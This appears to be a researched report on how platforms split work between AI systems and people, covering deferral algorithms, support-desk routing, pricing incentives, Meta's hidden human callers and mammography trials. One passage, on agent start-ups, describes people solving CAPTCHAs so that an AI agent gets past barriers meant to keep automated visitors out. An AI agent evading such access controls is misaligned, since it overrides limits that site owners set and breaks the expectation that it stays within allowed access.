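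MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, is a good test because the confidence score was nearly useless on it. The score was based on agreement among 20 answers to each question from the model Qwen3-4B. Even when all 20 agreed, they were right only 79% of the time, and below full agreement the score had little relation to accuracy. The simulated experts, whose answers came from the answer key, had a 35% chance of finishing a question in each round, so they could handle only about a third of the 100,000 questions. The table gives the regret, in units of one wrong answer, on MedMCQA and on NuminaMath, a set of mathematics problems on which the score was informative.

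| Router | MedMCQA | NuminaMath |
|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 |
| KL-PBD+, a less cautious version | 40 | 108 |
| Plain averages | 2,237 | 1,057 |
| Confidence score taken at face value | 2,579 | 232 |
| Learns accuracies but ignores the queue | 7,611 | 7,647 |

Learning the accuracies clearly helped on MedMCQA. On NuminaMath, trusting the score beat the standard KL-PBD but not the less cautious version. Ignoring the queue hurt performance most on both datasets. In a separate MedMCQA run where experts answered every question immediately, KL-PBD+ and its queue-ignoring counterpart had the same regret, so accounting for the queue helps only when there is one. The models were small by late-2026 standards, which probably affects the size of these numbers more than the ranking of the routers.

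### When the experts are wrong

Saketos and colleagues' model assumes that experts never make mistakes. A router that made the same assumption about people at the support desk would defer too many cases to them. It would calculate that a person saves $10 on a dispute and $65 on a fraud complaint, when the true savings are $3 and $25. Whenever a place in the queue cost between $3 and $10, the router would lose money on every dispute it deferred. Counting the person's expected errors, as the basic rule does, fixes this if the desk knows how often people are wrong.

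A harder problem is that the experts' answers are also the standard for judging the AI. Suppose every billing dispute has two possible outcomes, refund or no refund, and the AI and the expert err independently. The AI is right 85% of the time but agrees with the expert only 80% of the time, so it looks worse than it is. If the same misleading receipts fool both of them, agreement can be as high as 92%, and the AI looks better than it is. More checking by the same experts wouldn't correct either figure.

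*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows for experts who make mistakes, come and go, and become more or less reliable over time. Its router usually picks the available option with the highest score but sometimes picks one at random, so it keeps getting information about options that look bad. The guarantee is weaker, with regret growing as the number of tasks to the power of two-thirds, so cutting the extra loss per task to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many tasks. Under a further condition, regret grows with the square root of the number of tasks, and the same cut takes 100 times as many. The method leaves out the queue. It also assumes that the system finds out whether the chosen answer was right even when the AI gave it, which is information a support desk usually lacks.

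### Controlling the AI and the staff together

A platform can also manage its queue by changing how much it uses the AI and what its staff work on next. Montanari and colleagues study both decisions together in their July 2026 model, where one person backs up a chatbot and each type of task has its own queue.

When a task arrives, the controller multiplies the number of tasks of that type waiting, the penalty for leaving one unfinished, and the rate at which the chatbot resolves that type. If the product reaches a set level, the chatbot tries the task; otherwise the task goes straight to the human queue. The person works on the type with the highest product of queue length, penalty and speed of completion.

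The controller uses optimistic estimates of the chatbot's success rate, whereas KL-PBD uses pessimistic estimates of its AI's. Both push the system toward the action it can learn from. Here the system learns about the chatbot only by using it, so an estimate that is too high leads to a trial that corrects it. In Saketos and colleagues' model, the estimate has to be too low because the system learns only when it defers.

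Montanari and colleagues prove that regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks and that the backlog grows more slowly than time. In simulations with five invented task types, their method beat a chatbot that was always on, one that was always off, and a version of their method without the optimism. But the model penalizes only tasks left unfinished at the end, not the time customers wait before then. With the proof's settings for 10,000 tasks, a chatbot that resolves 82% of tasks of the most common simulated type would stay off until 54 of those tasks were waiting.

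The paper's condition for a stable queue is more useful in practice. Staff must have enough time to handle everything the chatbot would fail to resolve if it tried every task. If the AI tried every ticket at the support desk, it would get 12 order-status tickets, 45 disputes and 40 fraud complaints wrong each day, and people would need 28.3 hours to fix them. With fewer staff hours than that, the backlog would grow every day, however the tasks were routed. This figure assumes that customers or staff notice every failure.

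### Fixed shares and daily limits

Some employers set people's workload in advance, for example by giving 90% of tasks to the AI and 10% to a person. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) work out the most accurate assignment under such limits. Each task goes to the worker with the highest expected accuracy after subtracting a constant for that worker, which keeps them within their share. With one AI and one person, the person gets the tasks on which they have the biggest advantage over the AI. At the support desk, a 10% share would mean all 75 complicated disputes, where people are 38 percentage points more accurate than the AI, and 25 of the fraud complaints, where they are 20 points more accurate. The paper's main tests count all errors equally, so this split ignores the fact that fraud errors are more serious. It also measures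 workload in tickets instead of hours.

A router can learn these penalties by keeping a running tally for each worker. In the experiments, a person with a 10% share who has just received a first task would have a penalty of 45 percentage points, which would shrink by 5 points each time a task went to another worker. The person would get another task sooner if their advantage on it was large enough.

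Wu and colleagues tested this on medical images with two AI models, each trained on data from a different hospital. When each model received half the images, the error rate was about 23%, compared with 16% for an idealized router with no limits and access to the answers. The method also beat random assignment, an easy standard, when a person and an image-recognition model classified noisy photographs. Routers using plain estimates did about as well as routers that explored deliberately, probably because the fixed shares kept sending tasks to every worker. A minimum quota for human review might therefore protect a platform from the lucky-streak problem. But these experiments revealed the right answer after every task, so they don't test that protection when feedback is selective.

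Workload limits in fraud review differ between analysts and change from day to day. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) handles this by assigning a whole batch of cases at once. One model estimates how likely the AI is to be right on each case, and a second estimates the same for each analyst. A standard optimization program then searches for the best assignment within everyone's limits.

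Assigning cases in batches prevents the router from wasting a specialist's time. Suppose a specialist has time for one more case and is 90% likely to be right on either of two. An ordinary analyst is 85% likely to be right on the first and 60% on the second. If the router assigns cases as they arrive, it gives the first to the specialist and the second to the analyst, for an expected 1.5 right decisions. Assigning both at once lets it save the specialist for the second case, which raises the expected number to 1.75.

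Alves and colleagues apply the limits on human time only when assigning cases, so they don't have to retrain the system when someone is away. They also argue against training the AI and the router together, because an AI trained to neglect the cases that people usually take will do badly on them when those people are away. Their method needs only one analyst's decision per past case, which is what fraud teams normally have.

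The test used synthetic bank-account applications and teams of nine simulated analysts, in six scenarios with different error costs and alert rates. The router reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The AI received about as many cases as each analyst, roughly a tenth of the total, so that the test would show how well the router had modelled each analyst. A real platform would let the AI take far more cases, so the saving could be quite different.

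### Fatigue

A daily limit on cases doesn't account for changes in a person's accuracy during the day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a radiologist who made a serious misdiagnosis on a day with 162 cases, when a typical load was 50. In their system, FALCON, the router uses both the new task and the number of tasks the person has already done in the session. FALCON is trained on simulated people, and each task sent to them affects their accuracy on later ones. Their accuracy rises during a short warm-up, then falls along an S-shaped curve until it levels off, and it doesn't recover until the next session. FALCON learns by trial and error over many of these sessions, with upper and lower limits on the share of tasks that people handle.

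Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four other methods on four sets of images, averaging accuracy over every possible split of work between the AI and the person. On CIFAR-100, a set of everyday photographs in 100 categories, FALCON scored 74.0% and the best of the other methods scored 71.0%. On the other three sets, FALCON led by 0.9 to 1.5 points. When the methods were trained and tested on the same fatigue pattern on CIFAR-100, FALCON led by 5.0 points if people tired rapidly but only 0.8 points if they hardly tired.

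The simulated fatigue was severe, with people's accuracy on CIFAR-100 eventually falling to between 40% and 50%. In a 1997 study of mammogram reading that the paper uses as a check, the share of cases that radiologists correctly recalled fell only from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. FALCON also performed best on images of colon tissue when fatigue followed that milder curve. However, the comparison didn't include the simplest alternative, a cap on tasks per session.

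Even the milder decline, 12 points, would take a support desk worker's accuracy on fraud complaints from 80% to 68% and raise the cost of each complaint from $55 to $79. The AI costs $80 per complaint, so a tired worker would save the desk only $1, and almost any queue for the worker's time would make the AI the better choice.

FALCON counts every task as equally tiring, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Most of the evidence on scarce human time comes from simulated people, but in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) measured how 800 real people performed under different workloads. The participants matched patients to appointment slots at a fictional hospital. For each group of 20 patients, an algorithm made the matches it was most confident about and left 5 to 20 patients to a participant, who had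 two minutes to match them, or 24 seconds per patient at the lightest load and 6 at the heaviest. In a pilot with a 90-second limit, many participants ran out of time.

The researchers then used a learning algorithm to find how many patients to leave to the person. The combined system beat both the algorithm and the participants working alone. The method relied on measured results at each workload, so it needed no assumptions about how time pressure affects accuracy. However, the researchers gave participants more accurate information about the patients than the algorithm had, which ensured that people could add something if they had time to use it.

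## How do working platforms decide in practice?

Routers in commercial use tend to be much simpler than those in research papers. Customer-service software typically lets a manager combine rules about the topic of a message, the software's confidence, the customer's mood and whether the customer has asked for a person. These rules don't compare the expected cost of using the AI with that of using a person, and they ignore how sending one customer to a person delays others in the queue. But a manager can read and change them in a few minutes.

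### Rules on support desks

Topic rules usually give the AI short, repetitive requests. An analyst quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Automating Call Centers with AI* names password resets, balance checks and appointment bookings as work that human staff don't need to do. Alibaba sorts chats into eligible and ineligible types in the same way.

Confidence scores in commercial software often measure something different from those in the research. Amazon Lex, a service for building chatbots, compares each message with a list of possible requests, such as "cancel an order", and scores every match between 0 and 1. If no score reaches the threshold, which is 0.4 by default, the bot does whatever the operator has chosen for that situation, such as transferring the customer to a person. A high score means that the software has recognized the request, not that it will handle it well. At the support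 desk, a message about three partial refunds and a cancelled card might match "billing dispute" with a score of 0.95, although the AI gets only 49% of the complicated disputes right. A threshold on this score therefore leaves difficult messages with the AI whenever the request is clear.

Mood is another common trigger. Zendesk, a large maker of customer-service software, sells a tool that labels incoming tickets by topic, language and sentiment, and managers can write routing rules that use these labels. Sending angry customers to a person makes sense if those customers are about to leave, but anger is a poor predictor of AI mistakes. A rule based on anger would send a customer who is furious about a parcel one day late to a person and leave a calm customer whose refund went to the wrong card with the AI. The rule can also act too late, because some customers get angry only after the AI has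 failed them.

Transferring customers who ask for a person ought to be the easiest rule to apply, but platforms can weaken it by having the AI ask what the problem is, suggest another answer and ask again before it transfers anyone. In a 2024 Gartner survey cited by Communications of the ACM, 64% of customers said they would prefer companies not to use AI for customer service, and their biggest worry was that it would be hard to reach a person. The survey measured attitudes, so it can't show how often platforms ignore or delay such requests.

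Figures for how much work the AI does nearly always come from the companies themselves. In Business Standard's *AI handles 35 per cent of all NoBroker conversations* (2026), the founder of NoBroker, an Indian property platform, said AI handled 35% of customer conversations and might handle 60–70% within two quarters. An executive at Zendesk, which sells software for automating customer service, told Communications of the ACM that AI would replace 80% of human work in email and chat within a year or two, and in phone calls within three to five years.

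Whether a high AI share is good depends on how well the router can sort the work. If the support desk's router can sort only by ticket type, the AI should get 60% of the tickets. If the router can also pick out the simple billing disputes, the AI should get 82.5%. Raising the share above 82.5% makes the service worse and more expensive.

### How payment shapes routing

Many companies judge their support managers by containment, the share of contacts that never reach a member of staff. At the support desk, the better router would raise containment from 60% to 82.5% and cut the expected daily cost from $9,340 to $7,765, so the manager's bonus would reward the right decision. But the manager could then raise containment to 100% by giving the AI every remaining ticket, which would increase the expected daily cost to $12,740. Most of that increase comes from errors on fraud complaints and complicated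 disputes, which customers may not discover for weeks, while the saving in staff time appears immediately.

Software vendors can face a similar temptation. In 2023 Intercom began charging 99 cents for each customer problem that its AI agent, Fin, resolved, and in 2024 Zendesk also began charging per automated resolution. Unlike a flat fee, this protects buyers from paying for a chatbot that passes everything on to staff. But a resolution is hard to define. Under Intercom's definition, a problem is resolved if the customer confirms that the answer was satisfactory or leaves without asking for more help. Customers who leave may have what they need, but some have given up or accepted a wrong answer.

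Suppose a vendor charges the support desk on those terms and also controls the router. If the AI takes all 100 fraud complaints, the vendor can bill for the 60 the AI gets right and for any of the other 40 where the customer leaves without objecting. That brings in between $59 and $99 a day. The vendor earns nothing from complaints that go to people. But the desk loses $2,500 a day when the AI takes the complaints, because each one costs $25 more than it would with a person, even before the vendor's fee.

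A different contract could remove the conflict. The desk could pay the vendor $55 for every fraud complaint, the cost of having a person handle it, and make the vendor bear the $200 cost of each error. The vendor would then lose an average of $25 on each complaint the AI handled, so it would pass the complaints to people. However, someone would have to find the errors and put a price on them, and the vendor would still pay nothing for any that went undiscovered.

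An outsourcing firm that charges for its staff by the hour has the opposite incentive, because it gains when the router sends too much work to people. A vendor with a flat monthly fee has little direct reason to care either way, although it might lose the contract if customers complain. That risk also gives a vendor that charges per resolution some reason for restraint.

It's hard to say how often payment distorts routing in practice. A convincing study would compare deferral and error rates at similar desks with different contracts, or at one desk before and after its contract changed. The public evidence is mainly cases of companies that cut back on human workers and then reversed the decision.

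### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer-service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost, which lowered quality. The company started recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person.

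This supports the idea that a cost target leads to too little deferral, since the head of the company said as much, but that is an executive's impression, not a measurement of how many chats went to the wrong worker. Klarna also kept the assistant, and in November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 staff, more than before the change of course. Klarna seems to have made it easier to reach a person while the AI continued to take on more of the work. Both staff figures come from Klarna and depend on how many chats it assumes a person can handle.

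In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls to staff by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologized, withdrew the cuts, and admitted that its assessment of the jobs had not considered everything it should have.

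The bank misjudged how many people it would need after routing, so its case is better evidence of poor staffing decisions than of a badly set router. This mistake is easy to make when counting contacts instead of hours. At the support desk, order-status tickets are 60% of the total but account for only 40 of the 140 hours people would need to handle every ticket. If a manager gave those tickets to the AI and then cut 60% of the staff, 56 hours of staff time would be left for 100 hours of work.

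### Freelance marketplaces

On a freelance marketplace, the customer usually decides who gets the work. The largest sites have mostly added AI to support that choice. Upwork's assistant, Uma, helps customers write job posts and suggests freelancers for them. Fiverr went further in February 2025 with Fiverr Go, which let selected freelancers train an AI model on their own past work and charge for its output. A customer who wanted a logo could buy one generated by an illustrator's model or commission the illustrator to draw it. The illustrator was paid either way, so in principle an AI sale didn't have to leave them worse off.

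Some smaller sites let AI agents and people bid for the same jobs. The customer describes the work and picks a bid, and the site holds the payment until the customer approves the result. Bidders know their own costs, and the site doesn't have to estimate anyone's accuracy, but a price contains little information about quality. Suppose the support desk put its billing disputes out to bid, and an AI agent asked for $1 per dispute and a person for $5. With expected errors included, the agent would cost $16 and the person $12, so the lower bid would cost the customer an average of $4 more per dispute.

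Holding back payment helps only with faults the customer can see. A buyer who can't read the language of a translation has no good way to decide whether to approve it. Ratings from earlier jobs are more useful, but an agent that has done 500 easy jobs can have an excellent average and still be a bad choice for a hard one. An agent can also bid on everything, because writing a proposal takes it almost no time, whereas a person has to decide which jobs are worth the time.

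### AI agents that hire people

RentAHuman launched on 2 February 2026 and reported 539,000 registered workers two weeks later. An AI agent connects to the marketplace through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI models to use outside tools. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* describes how the agent can then search profiles, book someone for $5 to $500 an hour and pay in cryptocurrency. The routing decision is easy, because software can't do physical jobs such as collecting a parcel. It is harder to choose a reliable person and check that the job got done.

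Early activity was very low for the number of sign-ups. When the site claimed more than 70,000 registered people, observers could find only 83 visible profiles. Landes attributes the gap to either technical faults or inflated numbers. About 70 AI agents had connected, and 13% of users had linked the digital wallet needed to receive money. If that means 13% of 70,000, there were still about 130 workers who could be paid for every agent. A $40 job collecting a package from a San Francisco post office attracted 30 applicants but had still not been done after two days. The most heavily promoted job, holding up a sign, was in effect a contest in which only three people got paid.

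*RentAHuman*, a profile published by the company's investor Y Combinator, gives the company's own, more positive account. It claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks, or four cents per user per month. It also describes a team of three, a move towards paid data collection, such as recording household chores to train robots, and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. These are more plausible sources of steady work than one-off errands, but an AI or robotics company that needs video of people folding clothes could hire them without going through an AI agent.

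### The people behind the agent

Other people do work for AI agents without the customer knowing. In September 2026, Meta opened a wider test in which Muse, its personal AI assistant, can phone a business to book a haircut or ask whether an item is in stock. Meanwhile, Meta told employees it had added a "human agent layer". According to internal posts described by Koebler (2026) in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, Muse could now hand a request to a trained person, who would make the call. The posts didn't make clear which calls people made or how often they made them.

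TechSpot's *Meta's Muse AI used human contractors for some calls* (2026), which draws on reporting by Reuters, says the test covered half of Meta's employees, who could opt out. One of the calls ended with a racist remark. Employees objected mainly about privacy. One tester learned only after the call that a person had made it, and worried about information they had shared thinking that only software would handle it. Meta answered that the contractors were extensively trained in keeping data safe, and an employee pointed out that training is not a security mechanism.

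This objection points to a harm that the routing formulas leave out. Someone may be willing to tell software about a medical appointment but not a stranger in a call centre, so a handover can hurt the user even if the worker makes the call perfectly. Asking the user first would solve most of the problem, and one employee pleaded for a setting that would let users choose. Meta said that it would release the feature only with proper disclosure, according to *Why Meta is testing a 'human concierge' for its personal AI agent* (The News International, 2026). *Meta Muse is People* (Siegler, 2026) reports that the company seems to have withdrawn the human callers for now, and that M, an assistant Meta launched about a decade earlier, also relied on people. By mid-November, all paying subscribers in the United States could use Muse's phone calls, from $20 a month, according to *Meta brings Pixel-like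 Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026).

Smaller companies are more open about their human helpers. CNBC interviewed several around the start of November 2026, and its report appears in Ukrainian in *Людей дратує коли їм дзвонить ШІ агент, частина компаній повертає людей-операторів* (Сизов, 2026). Marissa Mayer, the former head of Yahoo who now runs the agent start-up Dazzle AI, described a customer with several home repairs under way, including a broken window and a new glass table top. The agent mixed up the two and tried to work out whether the table top would fit the window. Dazzle's system flagged the task and passed it to a person, who sorted it out in seconds. Mayer said the agent would otherwise have used a ridiculous amount of computing and might never have found a good answer.

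That example also shows a limit of treating AI time as free, as the support desk does. When an agent keeps trying but makes little progress, a person may be cheaper, even if the agent would eventually finish the task. Another start-up in the report, Wajo AI, uses people for phone calls and for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites set to keep automated visitors out. The person may be no better than the AI at solving a CAPTCHA, and is there to get the agent past a barrier meant to stop it.

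Duckbill sells this kind of help to other companies. Its "human API" lets an agent send a request to contract workers much as it would call software. The company breaks each task into small steps that an average adult can do reliably. Its chief executive, Meghan Joyce, compares the model to Uber's. By its own count, Duckbill has completed more than 344,000 tasks and resolves 93% of those it receives, half of them in under four hours. It also advertises that it can raise an agent's completion rate from 60% to 95%.

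The last figure depends on the agent identifying the tasks it would fail and asking for help with them. An agent with a 60% completion rate would fail 40 out of 100 tasks. To reach 95 completed tasks with helpers who succeed 93% of the time, it would have to hand over about 38 of those 40. Agents that overestimate their chances of success as badly as those in the studies of long tasks would keep many of the tasks they should hand over. A simple rule based on task type could do better, because a company can decide in advance that every phone call goes to a person.

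### What people and language models weigh when they assign work

None of the rules so far depends on whether a person would enjoy the task. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and AI models consider enjoyment when they assign work. In the first of two experiments, 200 Americans from an online research panel played a manager assigning each of a series of projects to an AI or a human worker. For each project, they saw the difference in expected accuracy between the two, from 35 percentage points in the AI's favour to 35 in the human's. They also saw how much the human worker would enjoy the project compared with their usual work, from −100 (much less) to 100 (much more).

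The researchers then fitted a standard statistical model to the choices:

P(project goes to the person) = σ(a + b × accuracy difference + c × enjoyment)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and a measures any general preference for people or AI. The ratio b/c, the number of points of enjoyment that offset one point of accuracy, was 3.46. An AI that was 10 points more accurate would lose its advantage if the worker's enjoyment rose by about 35 points. Participants also gave more weight to sparing someone an unpleasant project, where 3.01 points of enjoyment offset one point of accuracy, than to giving someone a pleasant one, where it took 4.05.

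In the second experiment, another 600 people made the same kind of choice with each project labelled low, medium or high stakes. The exchange rate rose from 2.96 at low stakes to 4.03 at medium and 6.11 at high. Participants still considered the worker's enjoyment as the stakes rose, but they cared less about it.

Collins and colleagues gave the same choices to 21 language models, 40 times each, since companies may soon ask such models to assign work. Most of the models also took enjoyment into account, but 20 of the 21 responded more strongly to the stakes than people did. From low to high stakes, the exchange rate rose by about 3.2 points for people and by a median of 18.1 for the models. Seventeen models gave enjoyment more weight than people did at low stakes, and 19 gave it less at high stakes. Five, including GPT-6.1 Sol, always chose the more accurate worker at high stakes when accuracy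 and enjoyment favoured different workers. For 11 of the models, the high-stakes exchange rate was above 20, so a lead of five percentage points in accuracy would outweigh the largest possible difference in enjoyment.

A company that uses a language model as its router should therefore be careful about labelling a batch of tickets "high stakes" in the instructions. The label could switch the router from giving staff's interests more weight than a typical person would to giving them almost none. The choice of model also matters, because even models from the same developer differed widely. Of the ten models whose reasoning the researchers could measure, nine reasoned less about high-stakes projects than about low-stakes ones, possibly because a model that chooses by accuracy alone has little else to weigh.

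The exact exchange rates probably won't carry over to real workplaces. A point of enjoyment has no meaning outside the experiment's scale, and the participants were not managers and faced no consequences for a bad decision. They also knew both workers' accuracy and the human worker's enjoyment in advance. Each project involved a different worker, so participants didn't have to consider whether an unhappy employee would leave. Real managers face all of these difficulties and must also work within a budget.

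Even a small weight on enjoyment could change many assignments where the AI and the person are about equally accurate. On order-status tickets, the AI leads by only one percentage point. At the low-stakes rate, and with no general preference for the AI or the person, participants would give one of these tickets to a person who enjoyed it three points more than their usual work. Someone who spends most of the day on fraud complaints seems likely to enjoy it that much more. Giving these tickets to people would cost the desk an extra $2.20 each, or $1,320 a day if people took all 600.

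## Does routing beat giving all the work to people or all of it to AI?

Routing is cheaper at the support desk, where the better router costs $7,765 a day, compared with $10,660 for using only people and $12,740 for using only the AI. But those totals are calculated as if handovers cost nothing and customers didn't care who answered them. A full test would need an all-human group, an all-AI group and a routed group. Most field studies leave out the all-AI group, probably because few organizations want to leave an AI alone with real customers or patients.

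### Supervised AI on Taobao

The most detailed field evidence on customer service comes from the August 2024 experiment in which Taobao workers supervised an AI agent. Wang and colleagues published the results in May 2026. In the first two weeks of the month, people handled every chat. From 15 to 31 August, 302 randomly selected workers supervised the AI on eligible chats and handled all other chats themselves, while another 345 continued working without it. Alibaba labelled chats as eligible or ineligible for both groups, so the researchers could compare the same types of chat across the groups. They measured how each worker's results changed between the two periods.

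The workers were remote freelancers paid a fee for each chat. For ordinary chats, Alibaba multiplied that fee by a quality bonus. For AI-eligible chats, it paid by volume, whether the AI or the worker handled the chat, and the paper mentions no quality bonus. A worker supervising the AI therefore seems to have earned as much by leaving it alone as by stepping in to help an unhappy customer.

The study covered 680,676 chats, which lasted 7.7 minutes on average. After 43% of them, the customer got in touch again about the same problem within a week. Customers rated 17% of the chats and gave them an average of 3.57 out of 5. The table shows what changed when workers had the AI.

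| Chats | Share of total | Length | Repeat contacts | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-eligible | 5.8% | 15% shorter | +2.3 points, not significant | −0.412 |
| All others | 94.2% | 2% shorter | +0.2 points, not significant | +0.091 |
| All chats | 100% | 3% shorter | +0.3 points, not significant | +0.055, not significant |

(The paper gives 16.8% for the eligible chats and 3.2% overall. Those figures are changes in the logarithm of chat length, which differ noticeably from true percentages when the change is large.)

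Overall, the mixed arrangement was slightly faster than the all-human one and about as good. But the AI may well have left more problems unsolved. When the researchers analysed repeat contacts on eligible chats by day, the change was not significant, but the margin of error ran from a fall of about half a point to a rise of about five. When they analysed the same data by hour, they found a significant rise of 2.5 points.

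The higher ratings on the other chats are surprising, since people handled those chats in both groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that supervisors could concentrate better. Supervisors switched away from each of these chats slightly less often and spent six seconds less on other things, out of an average of 213 seconds. These changes are small, and the gain in ratings shrinks to 0.058 in the hourly analysis. Still, the gain applied to 94% of the chats, so it outweighed the loss on the rest. If both effects stayed the same size, average ratings would start to fall once the eligible share passed about 18%. A larger AI share might also free up more attention, so the actual threshold could be higher.

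The experiment doesn't show whether the AI saved money. Chat length measures the customer's time, and workers typically had three chats open at once, with or without the AI. The paper doesn't report how many hours of work, if any, Alibaba saved.

### What happened to the AI's chats

The software that monitored the AI raised two kinds of alarm. It raised a technical escalation when a request went beyond what the AI could do, often because the customer had changed the subject, and an emotional escalation when it detected frustration or doubt. Workers could also take over before either alarm went off. The next table compares each outcome with similar chats that people handled from the start.

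| Outcome | Share of AI's chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Customer rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | 21% longer | no clear change | no clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | 50% longer | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker's own decision | 12.3% | 10% longer | −3.2 points, borderline | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | 48% shorter | no clear change | −0.86 |

(Lengths are again converted from logarithms; the paper gives 19.1%, 40.8%, 9.5% and 64.6%.)

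In technical escalations, customers waited longer but seemed just as satisfied in the end. In one example from the paper, a customer had paid 653 but got back only 598. The AI replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem. A worker later took over, noticed that the customer hadn't claimed back a service fee, and refunded it.

Emotional escalations get most of the paper's attention, but they were rare. When each drop in ratings is weighted by its share of chats, roughly two-thirds of the total loss came from chats that the AI finished alone, which better handovers can't fix. Wang and colleagues attribute this part of the loss to how the AI communicates, because these customers came back no more often than those who had dealt with a person. Some customers may also give a low rating to anything they recognize as software.

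The argument for earlier handovers rests on timing and effort. Emotional escalations tended to come late in a chat, when the customer was already quite negative, while the other two kinds came earlier. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after an emotional escalation, versus about 10 after a technical one. A language model that graded the transcripts also rated workers as less active in asking questions and offering solutions after emotional escalations, though equally empathetic. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers try less hard when a chat looks beyond saving.

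Workers contributed 43% of the exchanges in emotionally escalated chats and 65% in technically escalated ones. Part of that gap comes from timing, because a late takeover leaves the AI with a bigger share whatever the worker does. Workers contributed almost the same number of exchanges in both, at 5.1 and 5.5. The pay scheme could also have discouraged effort, but it applied equally to every kind of escalation, so it can't easily explain the difference between them.

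The comparisons in the second table are also much weaker than those in the first, because nobody assigned chats to the four outcomes at random. The researchers paired each AI chat with a human-handled one that had the same type of problem, a similar opening message and a worker with a similar record, but they couldn't match chats on how the conversation would have developed. Some customers who lost their temper with the AI would also have lost it with a person, so the results for emotional escalations probably make the AI look worse than it was. The results for chats without escalation are biased in the AI's favor, because they include only its smoother conversations, while the human-handled matches include some that went badly. The AI's true effect on those ratings may be worse than −0.86.

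A direct test of earlier handover would set the alarm to go off sooner in a random half of chats. The experiment tested only the mixed role, but Wang and colleagues also discuss giving supervision to a separate team, which might spot trouble faster. However, that team would spend its days with frustrated customers and might lose its ordinary service skills, and the company could lose the higher ratings on the other chats.

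### Would a stronger agent do better?

Some of these results should become outdated quickly. In August 2024 the AI followed scripted procedures on a narrow range of standard problems, and people still had to finish 65% of its chats. Current models should handle more types of chat and need fewer technical escalations. Ratings are less certain to recover, since customers disliked even the chats the AI completed. The advantage of stepping in before a customer gets angry seems more likely to last, because it has little to do with the model's ability.

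Stronger agents may also be better at deciding when to involve a person. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people solved small mazes together. Each had a piece, and either piece could reach the target. On every turn, the model chose whether to move its own piece or give the move to the person. Three models that reliably solved the mazes alone almost always moved their own piece when the person had no advantage. When the person's route was shorter, these models gave the person the first move about 80% of the time. Command R, a much weaker model that solved only 22% of the mazes alone, showed no such pattern.

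That is encouraging, but the only human players were four of the paper's authors, and the models had a full map from which they could work out who was closer. A support agent has no equivalent information about how patient a customer is.

### Letting AI decide how many doctors look

Breast cancer screening provides the strongest evidence that routing can beat an all-human system. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and the great majority show nothing wrong. An AI can reduce this work by routing each mammogram to two radiologists, one or none.

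Sweden's MASAI trial tested using software to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram. The software scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and all others went to one. The software also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to ordinary double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening.

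There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. The trial set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%. The best estimate was a 12% fall, with a margin of error from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial met its goal but did not show that AI lowers the rate. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of the cancers present, compared with 73.8% without it, and the rate of false alarms was the same. Radiologists made 61,248 readings with AI and 109,692 without it, a 44% reduction, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*.

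This trial is about the strongest evidence available for comparing routing with all-human work. It didn't test leaving everything to AI, because at least one radiologist read every scan. Jessie Gommers, its first author, told ScienceBlog that the trial doesn't support replacing staff. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* notes the further limitation that the trial took place only in Sweden.

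Germany's PRAIM study was larger but not randomized. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the AI. The AI tagged the least suspicious scans as normal. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious scans clear, the AI showed an alert prompting a second look. With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and they called back slightly fewer women for further tests.

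Radiologists could choose which software to use. Some read the scans tagged normal in the AI software, then switched to their usual software for the difficult ones, so the AI group had too many easy cases. The researchers corrected for this by giving most weight to the kinds of scan and pairs of readers that appeared in both groups. The result held up under several other methods, but a study that needs such a large correction gives weaker evidence than a randomized one. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

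PRAIM is most useful for separating the effect of AI's advice from that of routing. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all those in the AI group. The normal tag could save work, but radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans in the AI group that had it. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged scans, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and 15% fewer women would have had to come back for tests. So most of the extra cancers were found through advice, while routing would have saved time but missed a few cancers.

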